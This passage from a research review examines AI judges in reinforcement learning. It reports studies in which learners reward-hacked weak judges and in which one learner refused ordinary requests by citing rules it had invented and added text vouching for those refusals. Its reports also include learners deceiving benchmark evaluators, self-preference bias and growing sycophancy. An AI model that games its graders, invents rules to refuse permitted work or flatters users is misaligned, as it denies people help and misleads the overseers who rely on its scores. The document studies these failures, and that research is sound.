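| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 43.0% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 26.8% | 89% | 21% |

Within each family, the larger judge prevented much of the damage. The smallest judges ruined the learner's accuracy, while Qwen2.5-7B preserved it. But none of these judges clearly improved it. The cause may not be the judges, because rewards from the answer key produced no clear gain for this learner either. For a learner with 1.5 billion parameters, however, the answer key raised accuracy by 5.4 points, and no judge produced a clear gain. Qwen2.5-7B accepted one solution that was correct until its last line,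 which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

Across model families, a judge's size did not reliably predict how often it accepted wrong answers. The three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended up accepting 47%, 76% and 89% of them.

To separate the effect of a judge's ability from that of its lead over the learner, Wang compared a 3-billion-parameter judge 6.3 times as large as its learner with a 7-billion-parameter judge 4.9 times as large as its learner. The smaller judge's acceptance of wrong answers began rising sharply about 2.6 times sooner and rose further, though it should have resisted wrong answers at least as well if the lead were decisive. A second comparison gave the same result, but 12 pairs were too few to separate the two explanations statistically.

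Only one of the judges was smaller than its learner, and it could solve the problems about as well as the learner could. In 2026 experiments that Wang cites, Kenton and colleagues used a judge weaker than the learner, and weakening it further sped up the hacking. That result fits either explanation, since weakening the judge reduces both its own ability and its ability relative to the learner.

### What the rubric leaves out

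A better judge can correct errors in applying a rubric, but it cannot make up for what the rubric omits. Suppose a rubric for a question about headaches gives points for naming five common causes. If an answer names four and still gets all the points, the judge has made an error. If another answer names all five and adds three invented ones, even a perfect judge awards every point, because the rubric has no penalty for false claims.

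Mahmoud and colleagues found signs of such gaps in their medical run with the strong judge. They had the panel of three models compare answers from the original model and the trained one. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. Without the rubric, it also rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness on a scale from 1 to 7, but lower for factual correctness (by 0.85), relevance (1.10), conciseness (2.91) and overall quality (1.02).

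Criteria that reward an answer for including certain content made up 90.2% of the rubrics' weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria that require an answer to be correct or to leave something out. During training, the share of content criteria that the learner met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

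These longer answers contained more false claims, but also more claims overall. Answers that met more of the content criteria did not have a noticeably higher *proportion* of false claims. The learner may have learned to say more without becoming more careful, which a rubric made up mostly of content criteria would reward. These findings are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test the explanation by retraining the learner with better-balanced rubrics.

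The panel's preference for the original model also depends on what it was told to look for when it judged without the rubric. It was told to rate conciseness, count false claims and mark down answers that list many items but get several wrong. These instructions were in effect a short rubric aimed at the habits that training had encouraged, and a reader who wanted thoroughness might have preferred the trained model more often. On HealthBench questions, where training made answers only 1.7 times as long, the overall rating fell by just 0.24 points.

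A stronger judge reduced the decline. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The remaining decline may come from the rubric, the strong judge's own errors, or both. The early-stopping signal would probably miss a decline caused by the rubric, because it measures only how far the learner has absorbed the rubric.

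Improving the rubric is a separate task from improving the judge. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a learner trained using rubrics written with access to reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, compared with 32.0 for one trained using rubrics written without them.

### Reasoning judges and deceptive answers

Another way to strengthen a judge is to let it reason before it gives a score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared judges that did this with judges that scored directly. Their standard was GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in the rubric experiments, which scored answers to general requests from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores, and the reasoning judges also learned to imitate its reasoning.

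The small judges then supplied the rewards for training the learners. GPT-OSS-120B only evaluated the learners, so any answers that deceived it did not come from training directly against it.

With the direct-scoring judges, training ended in reward hacking at every judge size, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The score given by the training judge approached 9 in most runs, while the score given by GPT-OSS-120B rose and then fell. With larger judges, that second score peaked higher and fell later. A penalty for moving too far from the original model did not prevent the reward hacking.

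A learner trained with a reasoning judge could still earn high scores from GPT-OSS-120B for bad answers. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, GPT-OSS-120B's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps, then climbed steeply alongside the training judge's. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 answers from a Llama-3.1-8B learner trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge. They found that it consistently refused ordinary requests by citing rules it had invented, and added text vouching for its refusals. GPT-OSS-120B kept giving such answers high scores even after the team rewrote its instructions to guard against them.

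The small judge may have learned GPT-OSS-120B's weaknesses along with its standards. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges without GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, and learners trained with those judges produced ordinary reward hacking, to which GPT-OSS-120B gave low scores. A judge that closely imitates a stronger model can therefore lead a learner to make errors that the stronger model misses too. If that model is also the evaluator, the learner will score well despite those errors.

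GPT-OSS-120B kept wrong credits to 15–28% in the rubric experiments but was fooled by these refusals. This may be partly because a rubric checks for specific content, and a refusal contains almost none of it. A rubric might therefore block this strategy while still encouraging long answers. But training still ended in reward hacking when Liu and colleagues gave a direct-scoring judge a rubric for each request, so rubrics are not a general protection.

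### When a model scores the benchmark

A second benchmark would normally expose a learner that has only learned to get high scores from one evaluator. Liu and colleagues tested the same learner on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark in which a model compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The training judge had instead scored answers one at a time. The evaluator on Arena-Hard was GPT-4.1, which had not been used to train the learner or its judge.

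On the creative writing questions, the learner beat the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 89.6% of the time. The much stronger Gemini 2.5 beat the same baseline 85.2% of the time, and OpenAI's o3 did so 92.4% of the time. With such answers, the score mostly measured how well the learner could deceive GPT-4.1. A benchmark scored by a model has that model's weaknesses, even if none of its questions have leaked into the training data.

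The success was uneven. The same learner scored 39.1% on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts, and learners trained from two other models did worse. But another Llama-3.1-8B learner, trained with an 8-billion-parameter judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the difficult prompts, again with deceptive answers. GPT-4.1 tended to treat requirements the learner had invented as the user's own.

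Both evaluators date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool. Still, the result weakens a common form of evidence for improvement, which is that a learner scores higher with two different evaluators. The learner may have improved, or the evaluators may share a weakness, and comparing their scores cannot show which. Liu and colleagues found the problem here by reading the answers.

### Accuracy on a test set and results in training

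Researchers usually choose a judge by testing it on a fixed set of answers, but the results can predict little about the learners that judge will produce. Liu and colleagues measured how closely their trained judges agreed with GPT-OSS-120B, on a scale where 100 is perfect. The 14-billion-parameter judge that scored answers directly reached 87.8. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached 85.9, and another of the same size that had not seen GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning reached 85.1. Only the judge with 85.9 produced learners that GPT-OSS-120B rated highly at the end of training, and those learners earned their ratings with deceptive answers.

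A more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the mathematics judge that later accepted single characters and gibberish. On a fixed test, the fine-tuning had raised the share of right answers it accepted from 49% to 62%. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports repeated training runs with a learner primed to produce such answers. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate than its original version, but the learner exploited it in all three runs and the original in only one.

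Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, also found that test accuracy is not a reliable way to pick the best judge, but drew a more reassuring conclusion. They trained Qwen3 learners with 12 judges on questions in medicine, finance and law. The table shows some of the results for an 8-billion-parameter learner on HealthBench's harder questions. Agreement is an F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false credits and is 1 when perfect. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 supplied the reference verdicts and graded the trained learners.

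| Training judge | Agreement with the reference graders | Learner's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 0.16 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B (same model as the learner) | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 |

Every judge in the table except Qwen3-8B improved the learner, including some that often disagreed with the reference graders. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3-8B agreed with the reference graders equally well, but the learner scored 0.34 when trained with Gemma 4 26B and 0.08 when trained with Qwen3-8B. Plesner and colleagues could not explain why the learner got worse with Qwen3-8B. Self-judging is unlikely to be the whole reason, because smaller learners trained with the Qwen3-8B judge also fell below their starting scores.

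Training length may explain some of the disagreement between this work and that of Mahmoud and colleagues. Plesner and colleagues evaluated their medical learners after about 100 steps. At step 100 in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, which used a similar number of questions per step, the learner scored 25.5% on HealthBench with the weak judge and 26.6% with the strong one. By step 450, the gap had grown from about one point to almost four. A weak judge may therefore be good enough for a short run but not for a long one.

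Plesner and colleagues also evaluated their learners only with rubrics, which would miss the kind of decline that Mahmoud and colleagues found when they evaluated without rubrics. In Plesner and colleagues' finance and law runs, answers grew from about 2,000 tokens to nearly the limit of 5,000, and by the end the limit was cutting off between 35% and 96% of them. The team did not test specifically for reward hacking, so it is unclear how much of the extra length was useful.

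Other comparisons found that test accuracy predicts training results well. In *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for judges in mathematics and engineering, a judge's accuracy accounted for 94% of the variation in the scores of 8-billion-parameter learners and 92% for 14-billion-parameter ones. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made the learner worse, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. In another experiment, on programming, training with a 30-billion-parameter judge led to a best score of 0.871, compared with 0.704 for a 4-billion-parameter judge. However, they also describe a judge that was far more accurate than a standard answer-matching program but improved the learner by only 0.8 points more.

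These findings are compatible if accuracy separates very poor judges from good ones but does little to distinguish judges of similar quality. A fixed test also misses new errors that emerge during training. Retesting the judge on the learner's latest answers would catch them, if the reference verdicts are reliable. In work by Plesner and colleagues, all three reference graders agreed on only 81.5% of criteria, so even a judge that matches one of them perfectly will disagree with another fairly often.

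### What a stronger judge costs

Reinforcement learning requires grading every answer the model writes, so a judge's price matters much more in training than in evaluation. At the prices Plesner and colleagues recorded, grading 1,000 HealthBench answers cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B. One of their medical training runs produces about 96,000 answers, so grading them would cost roughly $12,800 with Opus and $43 with Gemma. Most of the difference came from the price per token, though Opus also graded each criterion separately and reasoned for longer.

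Letting a small judge reason also takes a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues set aside as many machines for their reasoning judges as for training the learners, and a full run took about 120 hours. A judge trained to reason briefly used about 43 tokens per verdict, compared with 982 for one that reasoned at length. But the brief judge agreed less with GPT-OSS-120B (79.9 versus 89.3), and its learners showed more severe reward hacking. Judging answers in pairs took about six times as long as scoring them one at a time, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers.

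Plesner and colleagues found that always using Gemma 4 26B as the judge would have brought the learner's score within about one point, on average, of its score with the best judge they tried. They chose Gemma after seeing the results, so it may not do as well on other tasks. They also never trained a learner with their most expensive graders, so they could not measure how much the extra $12,700 would have improved it.

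## How a model takes on its judge's preferences over repeated training

A judge can change a learner without making an outright mistake. When two answers are equally good, it must still choose one, and it may regularly favor the longer one, the more cautious one, or the one that reads most like its own writing. Each choice is harmless by itself, but together they push the learner in the same direction on every prompt, so their effects, like other coherent errors, don't cancel in a large batch. In a loop of several rounds, these effects can also accumulate, because each round starts from the model that the last one produced.

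The best studied of these habits is *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in 2024 that models could recognise their own news summaries and favoured them. But a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, and later work has tried to separate this accurate judgement from bias.

### Telling self-preference from quality

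Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had judges compare their own answers with a rival's. They then subtracted the win rate that a panel of three other models gave to the same answers:

$$\text{self-preference} = w_{\text{judge}} - w_{\text{panel}}$$

Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to its rival's 52.3% of the time, while the panel preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so if anything Qwen slightly underrated its own answers. The panel is a rough standard, since it matched human choices on only 74 of 100 test items.

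By this measure, small judges showed far more self-preference than large ones, with 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 points for Qwen2.5-14B. Some of that difference may come from random guessing. A judge that guesses at random gives its own answers half the wins, however bad they are. If the panel gave a very weak model 8% of the wins, guessing alone would produce a gap of 42 points.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, kept the answer fixed and changed the judge. Eight models from four families each answered 620 questions that practising doctors had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without being told which model had written them. If $r_k$ is the place that judge $k$ gives to an answer by model $j$, with 1 the best, the bias is

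$$D_j = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \neq j} r_k - r_j$$

It is positive when the model that wrote an answer ranks that answer higher than the other seven models do. Every judge ranks the same text, so a model gets no credit here for writing well. The first two columns of figures in the table are calculated from the win rates and biases that Ansari and colleagues report.

| Model | Average place it gave its own answers | Average place the other seven gave them | Bias |
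|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Win rates alone would have been misleading, because they also depend on how good the answers are. Claude Opus 5 ranked its answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other judges also ranked them about second, so it could raise them by only one place, which it nearly always did. Qwen3.8-27B ranked its own answers near the bottom, but still slightly higher than the other judges did.

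The average is probably a little too high, because a judge that ranks its own answer higher has to rank some of the other seven lower, which worsens the places those answers get from outside judges. If all eight judges raised their own answers equally, the measure would overstate the effect by a seventh. A judge that ranks somewhat at random will also place weak answers nearer the middle, which might explain the small figure for Qwen3.8-27B. Neither effect comes close to explaining the two or three places by which the GPT models favoured themselves. However, physicians had not finished checking the answers, so a model may sometimes have been right about its own answer when the other seven judges were wrong.

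Hiding the authors' names did not reduce the bias. When Ansari and colleagues showed the names on 200 of the questions, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Removing the rubric also made little difference. The judges were evidently responding to something in the text. Style seems to explain a good part of the bias, because when Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same style, the self-preference of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2.

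Some judges favour other models' answers over their own. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored nearly equally. They measured how often a judge picked its own answer in both orders, then subtracted a baseline: how often it picked a given answer in both orders when other models had written both. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19.3%, against 42.2%. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of others, and three were near zero. The figures for six of the 17 models with a clear leaning mean little, because those models picked the better answer less than 80% of the time even when the difference was large.

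The baseline corrects for judges that choose by position. Yang and colleagues also intend it to remove general style preferences, but it can't, because it counts each pair of outside answers from both sides, which averages those preferences out of the baseline. A judge that likes bulleted lists and also writes them would therefore show self-preference even if it liked everyone's lists equally. Whether the judge favors its own lists or all lists hardly matters for training, since the learner would be rewarded for lists in either case.

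The models, questions and measures all differed between the two experiments, so it is hard to say why the directions were mixed here and uniform in the medical one. The models that wrote the best answers were not reliably the fairest judges in either experiment. Yang and colleagues had four strongly self-preferring judges choose separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, which reduced their bias by 31.5% on average. Asking a judge to reason before its verdict sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

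### From the judge's preferences to the learner's

These experiments compare answers by different models, but in most training loops the learner writes all the candidates. If the learner is also the judge, a bonus it gives to all its answers cancels out, but any preference among them remains. Ansari and colleagues cite work by Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, who found that judges rate text more highly than people do when the judges find it more predictable. Such a judge would favour the learner's answers that are closest to what the judge would write. A separate judge would then gradually draw the learner toward the judge's style, while a self-judging learner would settle into its own most typical style.

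A judge can acquire such preferences from another model. Many small judges learn from judgments written by a stronger model, usually GPT-4. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained copies of Mistral-7B on either GPT-4's or GPT-3.5's judgments of the same answers. The most relevant test paired deliberately flawed answers by GPT-4 with better answers by other models. The table shows how often each judge picked the better answer. The judges in the last two rows were trained only on examples where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had reached the same verdict.

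| Training examples | Source of the judgments | Flawed GPT-4 answers, first dataset | Flawed GPT-4 answers, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | GPT-3.5 | 26.9% | 31.4% |
| All | GPT-4 | 18.2% | 25.3% |
| Same verdict only | GPT-3.5 | 23.0% | 32.0% |
| Same verdict only | GPT-4 | 18.0% | 24.7% |

All of these judges did worse than guessing, presumably because the test used flawed answers that read well. The judges trained by GPT-4 did worst, although they matched human choices better than the others on ordinary comparisons. Learning from the stronger model therefore made the judges more accurate in general but less able to reject that model's bad answers.

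The last two rows suggest that written explanations pass on the preference. The verdicts in these training sets were identical, so the difference in results must come from the explanations. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4's explanations often praised features typical of its own answers, such as depth and extensive citations, and that a judge trained on them could miss that an answer was off topic. A written criticism can therefore carry a preference that the verdict alone doesn't reveal. This experiment trained only judges, but a learner that revises its answers according to such explanations would be exposed to the same preferences.

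A learner can also take on a judge's preferences by imitating the judge or a related model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) used the term *preference leakage* for a judge's tendency to favour learners trained on data from either model. If GPT-4 grades a small model that learned to imitate GPT-4's answers, some of the grade will reflect the resemblance between them. This complicates Sharma and colleagues' comparison of imitating GPT-4 with training on its feedback. Because GPT-4 judged the results, the test may have favoured imitation as much as it favoured feedback.

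Sometimes a trait passes between models through text that has no visible connection with it. In work on *subliminal learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a liking for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After training on those numbers, another copy of the same base model named owls as its favourite animal more often. Filtering the text for the trait can't prevent this, because the text contains no sign of it. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different base models.

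Self-rewarding loops meet that condition because each new model descends from the one that wrote its training data, whereas a judge from another model family does not meet it. A judge that returns only a score also gives the learner no text to imitate, though it can still pass on a preference through the answers it scores highly.

### What several rounds of self-rewarding achieve

Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B in three rounds. The first used examples that people had written and ranked, and the second and third used the model's own scores. Over those last two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, and its answers became more than twice as long.

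The researchers compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and they too found larger advantages over the starting model in later rounds. Agreement between the model's and humans' rankings of pairs of answers also rose slightly, from 78.7% to 81.7%. But on most of the tests with known answers, the model did slightly worse after the self-rewarded rounds than before.

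*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tries to improve the judge along with the answers. The same model writes answers, judges them, and acts as a *meta-judge*, which compares two of its own judgments of one answer and picks the more accurate. The preferred judgments then become training data for judging. To keep answers from growing longer, training uses the shortest answer among those with scores near the top as the preferred example, and the longest among those near the bottom as the rejected one.

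After four rounds, Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo had risen from 22.9% to 39.4%, with GPT-4 also scoring the comparisons. About 2.5 points of this gain came from ordinary fine-tuning before the first round. Without the meta-judge, the same procedure reached 35.5%, so having the model judge its own judgments added about four points.

The table compares plain win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, starting with the model just before its first self-rewarded round. The last two rows come from *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which used GPT-4o as the evaluator. Length is in characters. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math word problems.

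| Method and learner | Rounds | Win rate | Average length | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding, Llama 2 70B | 2 | 9.9% → 20.4% | 1,092 → 2,552 | 60.3% → 57.7% |
| Self-rewarding with length correction, Llama-3-8B | 4 | 25.1% → 35.4% | 1,943 → 2,005 | – |
| Meta-rewarding, Llama-3-8B | 4 | 25.1% → 39.5% | 1,943 → 2,003 | – |
| Self-rewarding, Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 6.0% → 19.7% | 1,324 → 1,882 | 53.0% → 55.0% |
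| Temporal self-rewarding, Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 6.0% → 29.4% | 1,324 → 2,063 | 53.0% → 56.3% |

Every win rate in the table rose by at least ten points, while accuracy on word problems changed by about three points at most, and not always upward. The win rates may still reflect real improvement, since none of these loops was designed to teach arithmetic and a model can learn to answer everyday requests more helpfully without learning to calculate. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows. But a win rate can also rise because the model has learned to write in a style that GPT-4 favors.

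Length is the clearest case. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* compares one round of ordinary self-rewarding with and without a length correction. Without the correction, the plain win rate was slightly higher (36.1% against 35.4%), but the length-adjusted win rate was slightly lower (34.7% against 35.5%). The differences are small, but they fit a preference for length that the learner's own scores share with GPT-4. Correcting for length addresses only that shared preference, not others that nobody has thought to measure.

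### How the judge drifts, and why the gains shrink

When two judgments of an answer gave different scores, the meta-judge initially chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time, but after one round of training it did so 98% of the time. Training the judge on these choices raised its average score from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. When two judgments gave the same score, the meta-judge also came to choose the one it read first 88% of the time, up from 48%.

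When nearly every answer scores close to 5, the model has few differences to learn from. Generous scoring would otherwise do no harm. For the last two rounds, the experimenters stopped training the model on its judgments and trained it only on its answers. Its agreement with human rankings had improved at first, but the gain did not last into the later rounds.

Wang and colleagues describe a related problem in the answers themselves. Over four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding, the difference in quality between preferred and rejected answers shrank ninefold, according to GPT-4o-mini. The two answers in a pair also became more alike in the model's internal representation of them. The consequence follows from the gradient of the DPO loss, the direction in which training changes the weights:

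$$-\beta\,(1-\sigma(\hat r))\left[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\right]$$

Here $\hat r$ measures how strongly the learner already favours the preferred answer, compared with the frozen copy. The bracket is the change that would make the preferred answer more likely minus the change that would do the same for the rejected one. If the two answers are nearly the same, the two terms nearly cancel, so the learner hardly changes.

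A shrinking difference in quality between answers is partly a sign of success, since it also appears when a model stops writing bad answers. But it also gives the judge's preferences more influence over which answer wins. Suppose one answer is better than another by 0.9 points, and the judge's mild preference for length adds 0.3 points to the longer one. The better answer wins even if it is shorter. If the difference in quality shrinks ninefold, to 0.1 points, the same judge picks the longer answer even when it is worse. Later rounds may therefore teach the learner relatively more about the judge's preferences and less about quality, though nobody has measured this directly in these loops.

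The gains tend to shrink. In the ordinary self-rewarding runs by Wang and colleagues, the first round raised the length-adjusted win rate by 4.6 points, and the next three raised it by 3.7, 0.5 and 2.4. *CREAM* (2024) describes a similar pattern in models of about 7 billion parameters and attributes it to bias that builds up in a model's scores of its own answers. Its method relies less on preferences that change from one round to the next. That should help with unstable judgments, but it would not catch a steady preference for length or a certain tone.

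Wang and colleagues instead keep the preferred and rejected answers distinct. They usually take the rejected answer from the original model, whose answers don't improve over the rounds. They also train a temporary successor to the current model and use its answer as the preferred one when it scores higher. Two rounds of this method, which took about as much computing as four ordinary rounds, raised the win rate to 29.4%, compared with 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding.

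Using a separate 6-billion-parameter judge called AutoJ worked about as well as using the learner's own scores, and a 13-billion-parameter version worked clearly better. This suggests that a stronger judge helps over several rounds. But AutoJ's training data came from GPT-4, and GPT-4o scored the results, so some of the improvement may reflect preferences that AutoJ and GPT-4o share.

### When a trait grows and when it fades

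Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* that a model trained repeatedly on its own outputs usually doesn't build up small preferences into steadily more extreme ones. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They gave each starting model one of seven traits, including superstitious optimism, a mystical and effusive tone, contempt for humanity, and sycophancy (agreeing with or pleasing someone at the expense of accuracy). Each model then produced training data for the next. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a run as amplification if the score rose at least 15 points above its starting level in the fourth round or later.

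In the first set of experiments, each round fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the previous model's answers. The traits mostly held steady or faded. With enough data, the mystical tone lasted for 20 rounds without growing. Some traits grew, but not reliably. Superstitious optimism grew when the experiment began with 24 example answers, but with 26 it faded almost to nothing by the sixth round. Roe and colleagues repeated the 24-example run ten times from the same starting model, changing only the random seed, and the trait never grew again. A case of growing sycophancy recurred in five of ten repeats, but in none when they also retrained the starting model.

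Results were similar when the models wrote standalone documents, a small-scale imitation of AI text entering pretraining data. Traits grew in 12 of 270 runs. In the clearest examples, they grew with 30 documents per round but not with 50. Growth also tended to ruin the writing. One model reached nearly the maximum score for superstitious optimism with answers that were mostly lucky emojis.

With preference training, by contrast, traits grew reliably over a wide range of settings, in some runs until they reached an extreme. Each round used DPO to make the model favour its predecessor's answers over the original model's, and training continued from the latest weights. GPT-4o-mini usually rated the text as coherent, although sentences became very short in the case the researchers examined most closely. When each round restarted from the original model instead, the traits mostly stopped growing.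 They grew only when each round used a lot of data and a learning rate that did not fall during training, and even then they stopped growing after the second round.

A simple calculation shows why restarting can matter so much. Let $d$ be the strength of a trait compared with the original model, and suppose that one round of training moves a model by 0.8 times the difference between the preferred and rejected answers. That difference is also $d$, because the preferred answers come from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. If training continues from the latest model, the new shift adds to the old one:

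$$d_{\text{new}} = d + 0.8\,d = 1.8\,d$$

If training restarts, only the new shift remains, and $d_{\text{new}} = 0.8\,d$. A trait with a strength of 10 grows to 18 and then 32.4 without restarts, but shrinks to 8 and then 6.4 with them. Real traits can't grow without limit, and the factor of 0.8 is arbitrary. If a round moved the model by more than the full difference, the trait would grow even with restarts, which may be what happened in the exceptional setting.

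The self-rewarding methods in the table all continue training from the latest model, which is the riskier approach. The method by Wang and colleagues is closest to the setup in which traits grew, since it also treats the original model's answers as rejected and newer ones as preferred. This contrast keeps the training signal strong, but it strengthens every consistent difference between the two models, whether or not it is an improvement. Only the judge's scores could separate improvements from other differences within the loop. Restarting from the original model each round would presumably limit this effect, but perhaps also reduce the gains.

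Growth of a single trait is different from *model collapse*, which Shumailov and colleagues described in 2024. Models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose variety and then quality, partly because samples miss rare phrases. A phrase that occurs in one of every thousand texts has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of a thousand, in which case the next model can't learn it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that collapse happens when model-written text replaces the original data, and that keeping the original data alongside it can prevent collapse. Restarting from the original model has a similar effect on traits, because every round then starts from something the loop did not produce. Roe and colleagues also suggest that collapse partly protects against runaway traits, since people are likely to notice a problem with a model that writes only emojis before it spreads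 its traits. Continued preference training offers less of this protection, because in those runs the models' output at first became more varied as the trait grew.

These experiments always treated the newer model's answer as the preferred one, to simulate users who come to prefer whatever the latest model does. No judge compared the answers, and a judge could stop the trait's growth by penalising it or speed it up by favouring it. Roe and colleagues point to sycophancy as a likely candidate for such growth when a company repeatedly updates a model on its users' ratings, because people may consistently prefer to be agreed with. Their experiments used small datasets, two model families and only 12 test questions per trait, so they don't settle what happens in training at a large company.

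## When critic and learner agree for the wrong reasons

A learner that slowly picks up its judge's preferences will agree with the judge more often, whether or not its answers improve. Agreement can also mislead within a single exchange. A critic may approve an answer only because it is deferring to something in its prompt, such as an earlier score. A learner may give in to a criticism that is wrong, or it may be aiming at whatever its grader rewards, which looks the same as doing the task well as long as the grader rewards good work.

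Honest agreement depends on how good the answer is. Experimenters can test for it by changing something other than the answer, such as the score attached to it, and checking whether the agreement changes.

### Critics that defer to an earlier score or a label

Zhou's judges mostly went along with the answer they were given instead of solving the problem first. Judges also defer to information outside the answer. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 or above counting as acceptance. GPT-5.2 had written the texts to be competent but unremarkable. In one condition, the judge saw only the task, the text and the rubric. In another, it also saw a note that called the text a revision and gave an attempt number and a prior score. The experimenters presented that score as real but drew it at random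 from between 0 and 3.99, so it looked like a rejection but carried no information about the text.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
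| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The changes in acceptance for the last two models are within the margin of error. Two of the most capable models shifted the most, so greater ability did not protect a judge. The effect was weakest for code review, perhaps because code gives a judge more to check.

A judge that believed an earlier score could reasonably take it into account, but a 1.0 should then lower the new score much more than a 3.9 would. On one creative writing task, GPT-4.1 gave the text 5.00 with no note, 4.80 with a note saying only that it was a revision, and about 4.36 with a note giving an earlier score, almost regardless of what that score was. On a summary, each point off the earlier score lowered the new one by about a quarter of a point. The note with the earlier score also contained an attempt number, so the earlier score may not be responsible for the whole effect.

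A shared history raised the judge's scores in the essay experiment by Pan and colleagues but lowered them here. Whether it raises or lowers scores apparently depends on what the history suggests about the text.

The same researchers also had GPT-4.1 review 222 messages that a smaller model had misclassified while screening messaging campaigns for prohibited content. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the errors when it did not see the smaller model's label, and 11.3% when its prompt included the label. The researchers then took 219 messages that the smaller model had classified correctly and attached a randomly chosen wrong label to each. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these messages fell from 76.3% without a label to 68.5% with the wrong one. Of the 167 messages it had classified correctly without a label, it gave 17 the wrong label it had been shown.

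The stronger model made about half as many corrections once it could see the weaker model's conclusion. A warning to ignore the note prevented the loss of accuracy on the correctly classified messages. But when GPT-4.1 scored a summary, the same warning didn't reduce the drop in score, and asking it to reason step by step increased the drop from 0.43 to 0.63 points. Leaving the earlier verdict out of the prompt is simpler than adding a warning or asking for step-by-step reasoning.

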